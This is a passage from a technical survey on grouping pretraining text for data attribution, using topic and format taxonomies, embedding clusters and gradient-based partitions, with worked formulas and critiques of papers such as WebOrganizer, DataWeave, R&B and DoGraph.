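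Varshney and colleagues also trained a faster classifier that works from an embedding of a page's first 512 tokens. Compared with the slower model, it did 2.1% worse on timeliness and 17.4% worse on one of the lists of document types. They attribute the larger drop to the need to read the whole document. Wettig and colleagues' classifiers also found formats harder than topics. So format, which embedding clusters mostly miss, also seems harder than topic to label with little compute.

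### How the definitions shape the findings

Some of WebOrganizer's categories are broader or narrower than their names suggest. "Science & Technology" contains physics, chemistry, biology, engineering and mathematics, so tracing a model's arithmetic to that topic would not show whether mathematics pages were responsible. "Education & Jobs" covers teaching methods, training and academia, but lessons are classified by their subject, so a low score for this topic would not mean that lessons are useless to a model. Recipes count as tutorials, so a high score for tutorials on a test of everyday common sense might come mostly from recipes.

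The labelling model also affected where the category boundaries fell. Wettig and colleagues found that models were uncertain when choosing between comment sections and discussion forums, and merged the two. The models saw only the text and URL, without the page layout that would help a person tell them apart. Scores over these formats therefore could not show whether, for example, comments under news articles make a model ruder than hobby forums do.

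Other teams have used different categories. *MrBERT* (2026) lists the subjects in a multilingual classifier from NVIDIA, with descriptions that the MrBERT team wrote after reading samples of the classifier's output. *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) defines 18 types of content by function and purpose. The table shows how some pages would change category.

| Page | WebOrganizer | Other taxonomy | Label there |
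|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | "Tutorial", together with how-to guides | Idahl and colleagues | "Procedural", separate from how-to guides |
| Zoology article | "Science & Technology" | NVIDIA's classifier | "Pets and Animals" |
| Report on a bill in parliament | "Politics", separate from "Crime & Law" | NVIDIA's classifier | "Law and Government" |
| Reddit thread | "Comment Section" | Idahl and colleagues | "Conversational", together with chatbot logs |

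In *Organize the Web*, Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that "there are many valid ways to define web taxonomies" and that theirs is not the ground truth. They also warn that a few discrete categories can hide important phenomena in online text.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) objects more broadly that groupings by dataset, website, format or topic are largely heuristic and treat every document in a group the same way. The paper instead scores individual documents by how closely their embeddings resemble those of benchmark questions. This may well be a better way to choose training text, but resemblance does not show that a document contributed to an ability, and the method lacks the readable groups that a taxonomy offers.

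### One label or several

Wettig and colleagues' classifiers compute a probability for all 24 topics and all 24 formats, but assign each page only the most probable of each. A physics tutorial for schoolteachers that gets probabilities of 55% for science and 45% for education counts entirely as science. One could instead split the page's influence score in proportion to the probabilities, and the group scores would still add up to the same total. But splitting the score makes sense only if the 45% means that the page is partly about education, and it may instead reflect the classifier's uncertainty about the page's topic.

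One extension Wettig and colleagues suggest is a hierarchy, for instance with "Science & Technology" divided into its disciplines. Influence scores suit this well because the disciplines' scores would add up to the score for science, so a reader could use whichever level answered the question. But the finer groups would be smaller, and label errors would distort them more.

Their other suggestion is to allow several labels per page, which Idahl and colleagues have done. Their labelling instructions are about 8,000 words long and cover 18 properties of a document, some of which allow multiple answers. A tutorial that also analyses different approaches is labelled both "instructional" and "analytical", and a guide to a programming interface can have three labels. They trained small models to follow the instructions in 57 languages and released labels for more than three billion documents.

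Multiple labels describe such pages better, but the groups then overlap, so their influence scores no longer add up to the corpus total. A tutorial with a score of 0.5 and two labels, for example, adds 0.5 to each group, so it is counted twice. In a regression, the share of analytical text can rise without any other share falling, so a coefficient no longer describes the effect of replacing one group's text with another's. Treating every combination of labels as its own group would remove the overlap, but 18 types would then give 171 groups even with at most two labels per page.

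Bournonville and colleagues allow two labels only if a page nests one structure inside another, as in a Reddit feed where each listed post has its own buttons for voting and replying. They warn annotators not to use two labels just because they are unsure. In the finished dataset, only 2 of 1,111 pages had labels from two genres. So few exceptions barely affect the calculations, though annotators also have less to disagree about with five genres based on layout than with 24 topics.

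It is not yet clear whether richer labels lead to better attributions. Idahl and colleagues compared their models' labels with those of a larger commercial model, Gemini-3-Pro, on 3,000 documents. They note that both sets of labels could share errors and that their categories reflect one team's choices. They have not tested whether selecting text by these labels improves a trained model.

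## Grouping by clusters of text embeddings

Clustering divides a corpus into groups of documents whose embeddings are close together. It needs no list of categories, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a recipe is a tutorial, and it works even when the whole corpus comes from a single crawl. The researcher still has to choose a series of technical settings, and changing almost any of them can move a document to another group.

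*Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (Peng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Topic over Source*) describes DataWeave, a pipeline that involves most of these choices. Applied to SlimPajama, which contains about 591 million documents, it produced 12 named topics.

### From a document to a vector

DataWeave first computes a vector for every document with BGE, a public embedding model. Embedding models have a maximum input length, and text beyond it has no effect on the vector. Suppose the physics tutorial opens with 600 words about its author's trip to Pisa before it discusses falling bodies. Its vector would lie near those of travel diaries if the limit were 512 tokens, but probably near those of physics pages with the 8,192 tokens that Wettig and colleagues' model allows.

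The opposite problem arises when one vector covers several documents. In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) packed documents from the Pile into sequences of 1,280 tokens, with a marker between documents, and clustered the sequences. One vector can then represent both a recipe and part of a news report.

An older experiment gives some idea of how much truncation matters. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) studied a way to judge machine-written text by sorting it and human-written text into the same embedding clusters and comparing how each is distributed over them. To see what the clusters depend on, they took 5,000 human-written web articles, altered half of them, and measured how much the two halves' distributions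 differed. Cutting the web articles to a third of their length made more difference than deleting every "a", "an" and "the". Shuffling the words made the altered half look completely different by this measure, so the clusters depended on more than vocabulary.

Truncation may have a smaller effect in other pipelines. Pimentel and colleagues took each text's vector from its last word, and truncation changes which word comes last. Averaging over all of a text's tokens, as Sam and colleagues did with their own small language model, should make the vector less sensitive to where the text ends.

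### Discarding dimensions

Computing distances between hundreds of millions of embeddings is slow, so many pipelines shorten the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps the directions in which the vectors differ most and discards the others. Sam and colleagues kept 64 dimensions, which they chose by running PCA on about 500,000 examples, and Xu and colleagues kept 50. Pimentel and colleagues kept enough to preserve 90% of the variance.

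PCA can discard the differences between kinds of text. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with the subject on the horizontal axis and the kind of text on the vertical one. The physics tutorial is at (0, 0), a physics paper at (0, 1), a recipe at (2, 0) and an essay about food at (2, 1). The subjects are further apart than the kinds of text, so PCA with one dimension keeps only the subject. The tutorial and the paper are now the same point, and no later step can separate them. Real embeddings don't have such clearly labelled axes, but PCA can lose any property that produces only small differences between vectors in the same way.

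In Sam and colleagues' tests, keeping more dimensions produced clusters whose texts had more similar losses. PCA also did better than random projection, which shortens vectors without regard to the directions in which they differ most. They could test 256 dimensions only with fairly large clusters, because forming many small ones in that many dimensions took too much computation.

### The k-means procedure

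Let $x_i$ be the vector of document $i$, let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ be the centres of $K$ clusters, and let $c(i)$ be the cluster that contains document $i$. K-means tries to make the total squared distance between documents and their centres as small as possible:

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

It starts from $K$ initial centres, often randomly chosen documents, and then alternates between two steps. It assigns each document to the nearest centre, and it moves each centre to the average of the documents now assigned to it:

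$$c(i)\leftarrow\arg\min_k\lVert x_i-\mu_k\rVert^2,\qquad \mu_k\leftarrow\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}x_i$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of documents in cluster $k$. Neither step can increase $J$, so the procedure eventually converges, but the resulting partition may be far from the best one.

For the four documents above, the random start determines whether the physics tutorial is grouped with the paper or with the recipe. With $K=2$, six pairs of documents could serve as the initial centres. Four of these pairs lead to a split by subject, with physics in one cluster and food in the other, and $J=1$. If both initial centres are physics documents, or both are food documents, the result is a split by kind of text, with the tutorial and the recipe in one cluster and the paper and the essay in the other. This partition has $J=4$, but the procedure stops there because every document is already nearest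 to its own centre.

The usual remedy is to run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest $J$. Xu and colleagues used ten starts. In the example, this would almost certainly give the split by subject, which has the lower $J$ only because the embedding places subjects further apart than kinds of text. If the two kinds were three units apart instead of one, the split by kind of text would have the lower $J$.

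Ordinary k-means allows clusters of any size. Sam and colleagues used a balanced version that limits how much sizes can vary, so that averages within clusters would be comparable between embeddings. With this limit, a document whose nearest cluster is full has to go to another. K-means also assigns every document to a cluster, so garbled pages and cookie notices go into whichever is nearest.

### From 10,000 clusters to 12 topics

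Peng and colleagues chose k-means because it needs relatively little computation, though each round still compares 591 million documents with 10,000 cluster centres, or about six trillion pairs. The average cluster contained about 59,000 documents. The researchers drew ten documents at random from each cluster, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote a summary of at most 20 words.

A second round of k-means combined the 10,000 clusters into 300. GPT-4o then gave each of the 300 a topic name of at most three words, based on up to 50 of the summaries. Many of the names overlapped, and some were much broader than others ("Gaming", for instance, is part of "Entertainment"), so GPT-4o merged the 300 into 12 final topics: community, education, entertainment, finance, health, law, lifestyle, politics, relationships, science, technology and a remainder called "others". The table shows the final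 topics of some of the original clusters.

| Content of the cluster, according to its summary | Topic among the 300 | Final topic |
|---|---|---|
| Salsa recipes | Cooking | Lifestyle |
| Antique jewellery businesses | Jewelry | Lifestyle |
| Pirate culture in media and events | Gaming | Entertainment |
| Recent discoveries in astronomy | Space | Science |
| Setting up programming tools on Windows and Linux | Technology | Technology |

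A high influence score for "Lifestyle" could therefore come from recipes or from jewellers' shop pages.

The later rounds move whole clusters, so a document placed in the wrong cluster at the start keeps the wrong topic. The 300 names cover about two million documents each on average, but GPT-4o was given only ten documents from each original cluster. If a cluster is nine-tenths travel diaries and one-tenth physics tutorials, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten documents is a tutorial, in which case the summary will not mention physics.

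Peng and colleagues chose the numbers 10,000 and 300 with the silhouette coefficient. For each document, this compares the average distance $a$ to the rest of its cluster with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means that the clusters are compact and well separated in the embedding space. It does not show that the language model under study would treat them as different. For the first round, 10,000 was the smallest of the four numbers they tried, so a smaller one might have scored higher still. They chose the final number of topics, 12, by human judgement and acknowledge this as a limitation. A later section covers how much the number of groups matters for attribution.

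### How well the names fit the documents

To check the topics, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the most relevant topics for individual documents. DataWeave's topic was GPT-4o's first choice for 57.23% of documents, among its first three for 81.19%, and among its first five for 90.19%. Assigning one of the 12 topics at random would give about 8%, 25% and 42%.

They conclude that these results prove DataWeave's effectiveness, which seems generous. GPT-4o would have assigned more than 40% of the documents to a different topic, and for nearly 20% of all documents, DataWeave's topic was not among GPT-4o's top three. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many documents have more than one subject. But GPT-4o also produced the topic names and the merged topic list, so the check is less independent than it looks. It also does not measure how often people would agree with either set of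 labels.

They also trained a classifier based on BERT, a small language model that computes representations of text, to predict DataWeave's topics from the documents. It was right for 84% of held-out documents. A document's topic can therefore usually be predicted from its text, though the errors on the other 16% could come from the classifier or from unclear boundaries between clusters.

The worked example in the summary prompt shows another weakness of short names. It contains three texts about scented oils: a list of ingredients with instructions for use, a rambling article on the health benefits of peppermint, and an advertisement for a blend with a eucalyptus flavour. The sample summary for all three is "Product description of essential oils". This fits the list and the advertisement but not the article, and a reader who saw only the name would not know that the cluster contained medical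 claims.

Peng and colleagues argue that clustering can uncover themes that human-defined labels miss, such as "Health" and "Relationships". However, the taxonomy that Wettig and colleagues wrote by hand has a "Health" category and a "Social Life" category that explicitly includes relationships. At the level of 12 broad topics, clustering found little that a careful person would have missed. It may be more useful at the level of the 10,000 clusters, since nobody could write a taxonomy that fine by hand.

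### What the clusters capture

Clusters can divide text that shares a single source label. C4 and Common Crawl each contained text from most of DataWeave's 12 topics, whereas its "Technology" documents came heavily from GitHub and the question-and-answer network StackExchange.

Clusters mostly follow subject matter. Wettig and colleagues' 24 clusters had an NMI of about 0.46 with topics and 0.13 with formats, and both values changed by at most 0.03 with 576 clusters. The 24 clusters were also more even in size than the written categories.

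With an NMI of 0.46, knowing a page's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its topic from the equivalent of about 21 equally likely topics to about five. For formats, the reduction is only from about 14 to 10. These figures are rough because they assume clusters of nearly equal size. Cluster 17, for example, might be mostly science and technology with some hardware and software, but contain tutorials, news, blog posts and product pages in roughly the usual proportions.

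Clusters of text embeddings can obscure the source of an ability that comes from a kind of text rather than a subject. Suppose a model learns to give instructions in the right order from tutorials about physics, cooking, chess and plumbing. Clustering would spread those tutorials across many groups, each containing thousands of other pages. Every cluster would receive a small positive score, and a researcher could easily conclude that the ability had no particular source. Grouping the pages by format would show that it came from tutorials.

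Embedding clusters also partly match source labels. In Xu and colleagues' three-way comparison, the embedding clusters followed the source labels more closely than the gradient clusters did. This is unsurprising, because text from GitHub or arXiv, an archive of research papers, differs from ordinary web pages in subject as well as origin.

### Experts and source profiles

Clusters can also be used to train expert models, which each specialise in part of a corpus. Wettig and colleagues cite *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) as an earlier example. If each expert had seen only one cluster, a researcher could attribute abilities to clusters more easily, by leaving out an expert and measuring how much performance on a task drops, without retraining. But the result might not hold for a single model trained on the whole corpus,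 which might use the same text differently.

According to Xu and colleagues, Domain2Vec, a method by Zhang and colleagues (2025), clusters document embeddings into "meta-domains" and represents each source by how its documents are distributed over them. A hobby forum might be 70% model railways, 20% electronics and 10% physics, and those percentages form its vector. The method still chooses how much text to draw from each source, so the weights apply to sources rather than clusters.

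Cluster scores can be correctly converted into source scores with such profiles only if each source's documents are typical of the clusters they belong to. If documents in the physics cluster had an average influence score of 0.4 and every other cluster averaged zero, the forum, with a tenth of its documents in the physics cluster, would get an average of 0.04. But if the cluster's score came mostly from textbooks, the forum would get credit for the textbooks' effect. Adding up the influence scores of the forum's own documents avoids this problem.

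### Comparing embedding models

Pipelines differ most visibly in their embedding models. Among the works discussed here, only Sam and colleagues compare these in detail. They tested five ways of computing a vector. Three used existing models: the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a general-purpose text encoder; BERT; and Gecko, a newer model that Google trained for retrieval. The other two used a language model with 200 million parameters, which they trained as a small version of the model under study. One averaged the token vectors at the model's input, which ignores word order, and the other averaged the vectors at its final layer.

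Their measure called variance reduction shows whether a clustering groups texts on which the language model has similar losses. It divides the variance of the loss $\ell$ over the whole dataset $D$ by the average variance within a cluster:

$$V(C)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[(\ell(x)-\bar\ell)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{C_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim C_i}\big[(\ell(x)-\bar\ell_i)^2\big]\Big]}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the dataset and $\bar\ell_i$ the average in cluster $C_i$. Take four texts with losses of 2.0, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.2, whose overall variance is 0.26. If the clusters are the two easy texts and the two hard ones, the variance within each is 0.01 and $V=26$. If each cluster has one easy and one hard text (2.0 with 3.0, and 2.2 with 3.2), the variance within each is 0.25 and $V$ is only 1.04.

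Sam and colleagues state that random clusters score 1. Under this formula, that is true of large clusters, but random clusters of five texts would score about 1.25, because the average of so few texts always lies close to them. This does not affect comparisons between embeddings at the same cluster size.

Cluster purity measures agreement with source labels. It is the share of a cluster that comes from its most common source, averaged over clusters:

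$$P(C)=\mathbb{E}_{C_i}\left[\frac{\max_s|C_i\cap D_s|}{|C_i|}\right]$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of texts from source $s$. If a cluster of ten physics texts has six from a web crawl, three from StackExchange and one from Wikipedia, its purity is 0.6.

The two embeddings from the small language model did best on both source purity and reduction in loss variance. Their advantage on the second measure held for all three training checkpoints and all cluster sizes. Gecko came third on purity but did poorly at grouping texts with similar losses, generally no better than the older BERT and USE. An embedding model can thus separate sources well without separating easy text from hard text. For most of the embeddings, most clusters had a majority of texts from one source.

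The small language model probably had some advantage, because it was trained with the same recipe as the model whose losses Sam and colleagues measured, while the other three embedding models were trained for other purposes. They sensibly conclude from this that an embedding model made for the purpose is preferable to a generic one.

Neither measure fully suits attribution. Sam and colleagues suggest that texts which consistently end up in clusters with similar losses will contribute to a model in similar ways. But a physics tutorial and an interview with an actor may be equally hard to predict, even if training on them pushes the parameters in unrelated directions. Purity treats the curators' source labels as the standard. A clustering with a purity of 1 would only subdivide the sources, so it could never group physics tutorials from a crawl with those from StackExchange, even though a researcher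 may want that grouping.

### Selecting text with each embedding

Sam and colleagues also used each embedding to choose training text. They formed clusters in which every pair of texts lay within a set distance, instead of using k-means. This gave roughly 170 million clusters averaging five texts each. They kept the text nearest each cluster's centre, which left 200 billion tokens, about a fifth of the Pile, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on them. They averaged three runs per embedding and tested the models on 23 tasks. The last column below leaves out LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

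| Embedding used for selection | Average score | Gain over random selection | Gain without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 51.92 | – | – |
| USE | 52.85 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| BERT | 53.07 | 1.15 | 0.6 |
| Small language model, input vectors | 53.13 | 1.21 | 0.8 |
| Gecko | 53.30 | 1.38 | 0.6 |
| Small language model, final layer | 53.83 | 1.91 | 1.4 |

All five embeddings beat random selection, and the small model's final layer did best. Gecko came second, but more than half of its average gain came from one task, LAMBADA, where it scored 40.1 against 21.4 for random selection. Without LAMBADA, Gecko, BERT and USE score about the same. The simple average of input vectors did about as well as Gecko and needs very little computation.

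This experiment tests data selection, not attribution. The scores measure how well each embedding identified redundant text, and they do not assign any ability to any group. Good results with clusters of five near-duplicates are also weak evidence about groups of a million documents on the same broad subject.

### The corpus and the random start

K-means places more centres where there are more documents, so the clusters depend on the corpus they are fitted to. Pimentel and colleagues demonstrated this with three collections of labelled texts: restaurant and business reviews labelled by sentiment, news stories labelled by author, and newsgroup posts labelled by topic. They fitted one set of clusters to WebText, a general collection of web pages, and another to each labelled collection. They gave each cluster the most common label among its training texts and used these cluster labels to predict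 the labels of new texts.

Clusters fitted to WebText predicted sentiment reasonably well, at least when there were many of them, but not author or topic. Clusters fitted to the labelled collections predicted all three. The embeddings therefore contained information about author and topic in both cases, but k-means separated texts by author and topic only when those were the main differences between them. Wettig and colleagues did obtain topical clusters, but in a very different setting. Pimentel and colleagues used vectors from GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, and only a few thousand articles.

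A cluster fitted to one corpus may not be a sensible group for attribution in another. If clusters fitted to general web text are applied to a corpus with a large collection of physics papers, mechanics, optics and astronomy might all fall into one science cluster, and their effects on the model would be indistinguishable. Refitting the clusters would probably separate these subjects, but the new clusters would not match the old ones, so scores from the two corpora could not be compared group by group. The clusters also depend on the mix of documents in the sample. Xu and colleagues took at most 20,000 documents from each of the seven SlimPajama sources, which gives small sources more influence over the cluster centres than they would have in the full corpus.

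It is less clear how much the clusters change when the corpus stays the same and only the random seed or only the embedding model changes. The results described in this section do not include a count of the documents that switch cluster. Xu and colleagues used a single embedding model and one fixed seed for their ten starts. Pimentel and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds and found little variation, but they measured the final quality score for machine-written text, which can stay the same while individual documents switch cluster. Sam and colleagues' embeddings differed in purity and variance reduction, so they cannot have produced identical clusters, but these figures do not show how many documents moved. Research on clustering outside this area may well have measured how many documents switch.

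A researcher who attributes an ability to a cluster can test whether the finding depends on the random start. This involves running k-means with several seeds, computing the NMI between the resulting partitions, and summing the documents' influence scores again under each one. If the physics tutorials stay together and their cluster keeps its high score, the finding does not depend on the seed. If they scatter, cluster 17's high score is partly an accident of the seed. Testing more seeds requires no new embeddings, but testing a second embedding model requires embedding the whole corpus again.

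## Grouping by the model's own gradients or losses

Websites, topics and embedding clusters group texts the same way whichever language model is under study, but attribution concerns how a text affected one particular model. Some researchers therefore group texts by that model's own training signals, putting two together if training on them changes the parameters in similar ways. A physics tutorial might then share a group with worked answers from a mathematics forum but not with a news story about physicists.

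### The similarity of two gradients

Let $g_i=\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss on text $i$. One training step on that text, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_i$. The loss on another text $j$ then changes by approximately

$$\ell(z_j,\theta-\eta g_i)-\ell(z_j,\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_i^{\top}g_j$$

The inner product $g_i^{\top}g_j$ is the usual measure of gradient similarity. When it is positive, a small gradient step on one text lowers the loss on the other. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for the tutorial, (1, 2) for a forum answer and (−1, 1) for a recipe. The tutorial's inner product is 4 with the forum answer and −1 with the recipe. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the tutorial lowers the loss on the answer by about 0.04 and raises the loss on the recipe by about 0.01.

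The length of a gradient also affects which texts are grouped together. A harder physics text with gradient (6, 3) pushes the parameters in the same direction as the tutorial, but three times as far. K-means compares squared distances, and the tutorial's squared distance from the harder text is 20, but from the recipe it is 9, so k-means would tend to group the tutorial with the recipe. If the researcher first scales every gradient to length 1, the two physics texts have the same gradient.

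### Loss trajectories

Losses take less computation than gradients. A researcher can record the loss on each text at several checkpoints and cluster the resulting lists of numbers, called loss trajectories. Computing a loss takes only a forward pass, about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, and each trajectory is only a few numbers long.

Between two nearby checkpoints, the loss on a text changes by approximately the inner product of its gradient with the movement of the parameters, as in the formula above. The loss trajectory therefore doesn't reflect any part of the gradient perpendicular to that movement. For example, if training moves only the first parameter, the tutorial at (2, 1) and a text at (2, −5) have the same loss curve, although their gradients point in quite different directions.

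Losses can also help measure how existing groups affect one another. Skill-It, a data-mixing method from 2023, trains a model briefly on each group and uses the resulting losses on evaluation data to build a graph of these effects.

### Regrouping instruction data

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a method called R&B, short for Regroup & Balance. They start from a theory of what a good partition looks like in terms of gradients. Every text has an alignment, which is the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the evaluation loss. They call a partition stable if the group with the highest average alignment cannot raise that average by exchanging a text with another group. For two groups of equal size, they prove that the possible gain $R$ from exchanges satisfies

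$$R\le\max\left\{0,\tfrac12\,(r_1+r_2-\delta)\right\}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the largest distances of any text's alignment from its group's average, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages. If the averages are 5 and 2 and no text strays more than 1 from its own group's average, exchanges gain nothing. If texts stray by up to 2, the gain could be as large as 0.5. Since the evaluation gradient may point in any direction, good groups should be compact and far apart in as many directions as possible.

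The method itself has five steps:

1. Compute a vector for every training example with ModernBERT-embed, a public embedding model that accepts long texts.
2. Run k-means on these vectors with a range of cluster numbers.
3. Compute the silhouette coefficient of each result and keep the number of clusters with the highest value.
4. Assign each evaluation example to the nearest cluster.
5. Train the model in rounds, sampling equally from all clusters at first. After each round, compute the inner products between the clusters' average gradients in the model's final layer, and sample more from clusters whose gradients align with those of the evaluation mix.

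The language model's gradients are therefore used only in step 5, after the groups are fixed. The groups are clusters of embeddings, which Ge and colleagues say are "assumed to mimic the gradients of the model being learned". They did test their use of the silhouette coefficient, by training models with many different numbers of clusters. The coefficient correlated moderately to strongly with the final loss on three of the four datasets they used.

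The table gives the evaluation loss of a 125-million-parameter model on three collections of instructions and answers. "Balanced" means step 5 adjusted the sampling.

| Dataset | Original categories → clusters | Loss with equal sampling | Loss when balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 38 → 30 | 2.591 → 2.454 | 2.520 → 2.381 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions, new tasks in evaluation | 60 → 100 | 2.877 → 2.871 | no original run, 2.859 |
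| Dolly-15k | 8 → 7 | 2.788 → 2.761 | 2.783 → 2.765 |

With equal sampling, regrouping lowered the loss by about 5% on the first dataset and by 1% or less on the others. It made each of two competing mixing methods worse in one case. On a collection of worked reasoning problems, replacing 54 sources with 10 clusters lowered the loss from 0.7517 to 0.7449, and balancing gave no further improvement.

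These gains may come from better groups or from the change in mixture that regrouping causes. If one category has 90% of the examples and another has 10%, sampling them equally overrepresents the small one, whereas sampling equally from two clusters of equal size keeps the natural proportions. A run in natural proportions would have separated the two explanations, but the main comparisons do not include one.

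Dolly-15k's examples came with eight task categories, such as summarization, classification, brainstorming and creative writing. The seven clusters group them differently. One is about music, one about sports and one about entertainment and pop culture, and another contains general knowledge questions. The other three keep some trace of the task: extraction and summaries about companies and historical figures, classification of animals and household items, and brainstorming about lifestyle. Ge and colleagues suggest that the clusters may offer insight into how language models organise information. That does not follow, because the clusters come from the embedding model, and clusters of text embeddings also tend to follow subject matter on web pages.

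These are also instruction data, meaning requests paired with answers, and people had already sorted the requests by task. Web pages have no such task labels, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether clusters would beat source or format labels in pretraining.

### Groups that change during training

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) cluster the gradients themselves in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, an ACL short paper. They conclude that people and models divide text differently.

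Their theory defines a domain as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. For two domains $P_1$ and $P_2$ with average gradients $\bar g(P_1)$ and $\bar g(P_2)$, they show that

$$\lVert\bar g(P_1)-\bar g(P_2)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}_{P_1,P_1}[k]+\mathbb{E}_{P_2,P_2}[k]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1,P_2}[k],\qquad k(s,s')=g(s)^{\top}g(s')$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the average similarities between texts within each domain, minus twice the average similarity between texts from different domains. This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions. The proof is for a simplified Transformer with linearised attention, but the identity holds more widely because it follows from expanding the square.

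The theorem implies that domains with different average gradients must be different distributions, but different distributions can also have the same average gradient. For example, if one domain consists of texts with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in equal numbers, and the other of texts with (0, 1) and (0, −1) in equal numbers, both average to zero, so the distance between them is zero. The theorem therefore gives a reason to compare groups by their gradients, but it doesn't show that clustering gradients finds the right groups.

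The evidence on whether a model's gradients group texts by source is visual. Xu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on a fifth of SlimPajama, projected the gradients of individual texts onto their main directions at several points in training, and coloured each text by source. At the start, sources such as Wikipedia, books and arXiv formed separate clouds, which later merged. An untrained model's gradients probably reflect little more than which tokens a text contains, which would explain the early separation. The later overlap is limited evidence that the gradients stopped separating sources, since texts that overlap in a two-dimensional picture may still be far apart in other directions, and the plots come without a numerical measure of agreement with the source labels.

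The mixing method DoGraph compresses each text's gradient to 5,000 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and then groups the texts into 11 clusters with k-means. It updates the model with a weighted sum of the clusters' average gradients. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| Model size and corpus | Equal weights | Best competing method | DoGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
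| 210 million, SlimPajama | 33.3 | 36.2 | 36.4 |
| 300 million, SlimPajama | 35.4 | 37.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.1 billion, the Pile | 40.9 | 42.1 | 42.5 |
| 3 billion, the Pile | 41.5 | 42.2 | 43.1 |

DoGraph led in every comparison, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. On SlimPajama, the best competitor was a method that weights individual texts by their loss and uses no groups.

The rule for weighting the clusters also mattered a good deal. With the best of four rules, the 300-million-parameter model had a validation perplexity of 3.09, just ahead of the loss-based method at 3.10. With the worst rule it had 3.31, no better than DoReMi, which uses source labels, at 3.30. These figures may be losses, because a perplexity of 3 would be implausibly low for such a small model. The experiments do not combine DoGraph's weighting with source labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the clusters.

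A more basic difficulty for attribution is that the clusters change during training. Xu and colleagues describe a new partition for every epoch in the main text, but a new one for every mini-batch (the texts used in one training step) in the appendix. A mini-batch in the GPT-2 runs had 48 texts, or about four per cluster. If the partition changes at every step, cluster 3 in one step has no connection with cluster 3 in the next, and nobody could say what cluster 3 contributed to the finished model.

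### Three partitions of the same documents

In their survey of data strategies, which shares its first author with the DoGraph paper, Xu and colleagues quantitatively compared partitions by meaning and by gradient, using their sample of 115,839 SlimPajama documents. To partition by meaning, they embedded the documents with stella_en_400M_v5, a retrieval model. To partition by gradient, they used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned language model. They compressed its gradients as in TRAK, an earlier attribution method, and scaled each one to length 1. They then ran the same k-means procedure on both sets of vectors, with seven clusters to match the seven sources.

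They measured agreement with NMI and with the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of documents that two partitions treat alike and subtracts the number expected by chance. It is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correction matters in small samples. In the earlier example of four documents, where one cluster held the actor interview and the other held the remaining three, the NMI between topics and clusters is 0.34, but the adjusted Rand index is exactly 0.

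The embedding clusters agreed most with the source labels, and the two kinds of cluster agreed least with each other. This order held with 25 and with 100 clusters. The larger numbers make the result more convincing because 100 clusters cannot match seven sources perfectly. If all groups were equally large, the NMI between the 100 clusters and the sources could be at most about 0.59. The two kinds of cluster still agreed least, although two partitions into 100 clusters can reach an NMI of 1.

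This is evidence against the assumption behind R&B, since text embeddings were a poor substitute for gradients, at least in this sample. The comparison does not show which partition is better, because Xu and colleagues did not train any model on these groups, and they conclude that no definition of a domain is known to be generally preferable. Noise in the gradient clusters could also have lowered the agreement. Compressing the gradients again with a different random projection and reclustering them would test this. If the two sets of gradient clusters matched well, noise would not explain the disagreement with the embeddings.

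### What gradient groups cost

A gradient has one number for each model parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, storing full gradients for SlimPajama's 591 million documents would take about 2.4 million terabytes. Compressing each gradient to 5,000 numbers would reduce this to about 12 terabytes. Calculating the gradients would still take roughly as much compute as one training pass over the corpus, and they would have to be recalculated for a second checkpoint.

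Groups computed with a small model could be used for a large one if they carried over. Xu and colleagues report that, in experiments with a method called DIDS, groups did carry over between model sizes, but that there is no theoretical guarantee of this. The groups can also change during training, as the DoGraph plots suggest, so gradient groups from the final checkpoint may be a poor fit for the period when the model acquired the ability under study.

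Gradient clusters may also be harder to name than embedding clusters. Texts in an embedding cluster usually share a subject, but a gradient cluster might contain a tutorial, a legal notice and some code, grouped together because they would change the model's parameters in similar ways. A later section covers groups built from the model's interpretable features, which are one attempt to avoid this problem.

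The most serious problem for attribution is circularity. Writing $v=H^{-1}\nabla f(\theta)$, a document's influence score is $v^{\top}g_z$, apart from the constant $1/N$. For any two documents,

$$|v^{\top}g_z-v^{\top}g_{z'}|\le\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert g_z-g_{z'}\rVert$$

K-means on gradients makes the last factor small within each cluster, so documents in a cluster will tend to have similar influence scores for any target, even if they have nothing else in common. Consistent scores within a gradient cluster are therefore not evidence that the cluster is a real kind of text.

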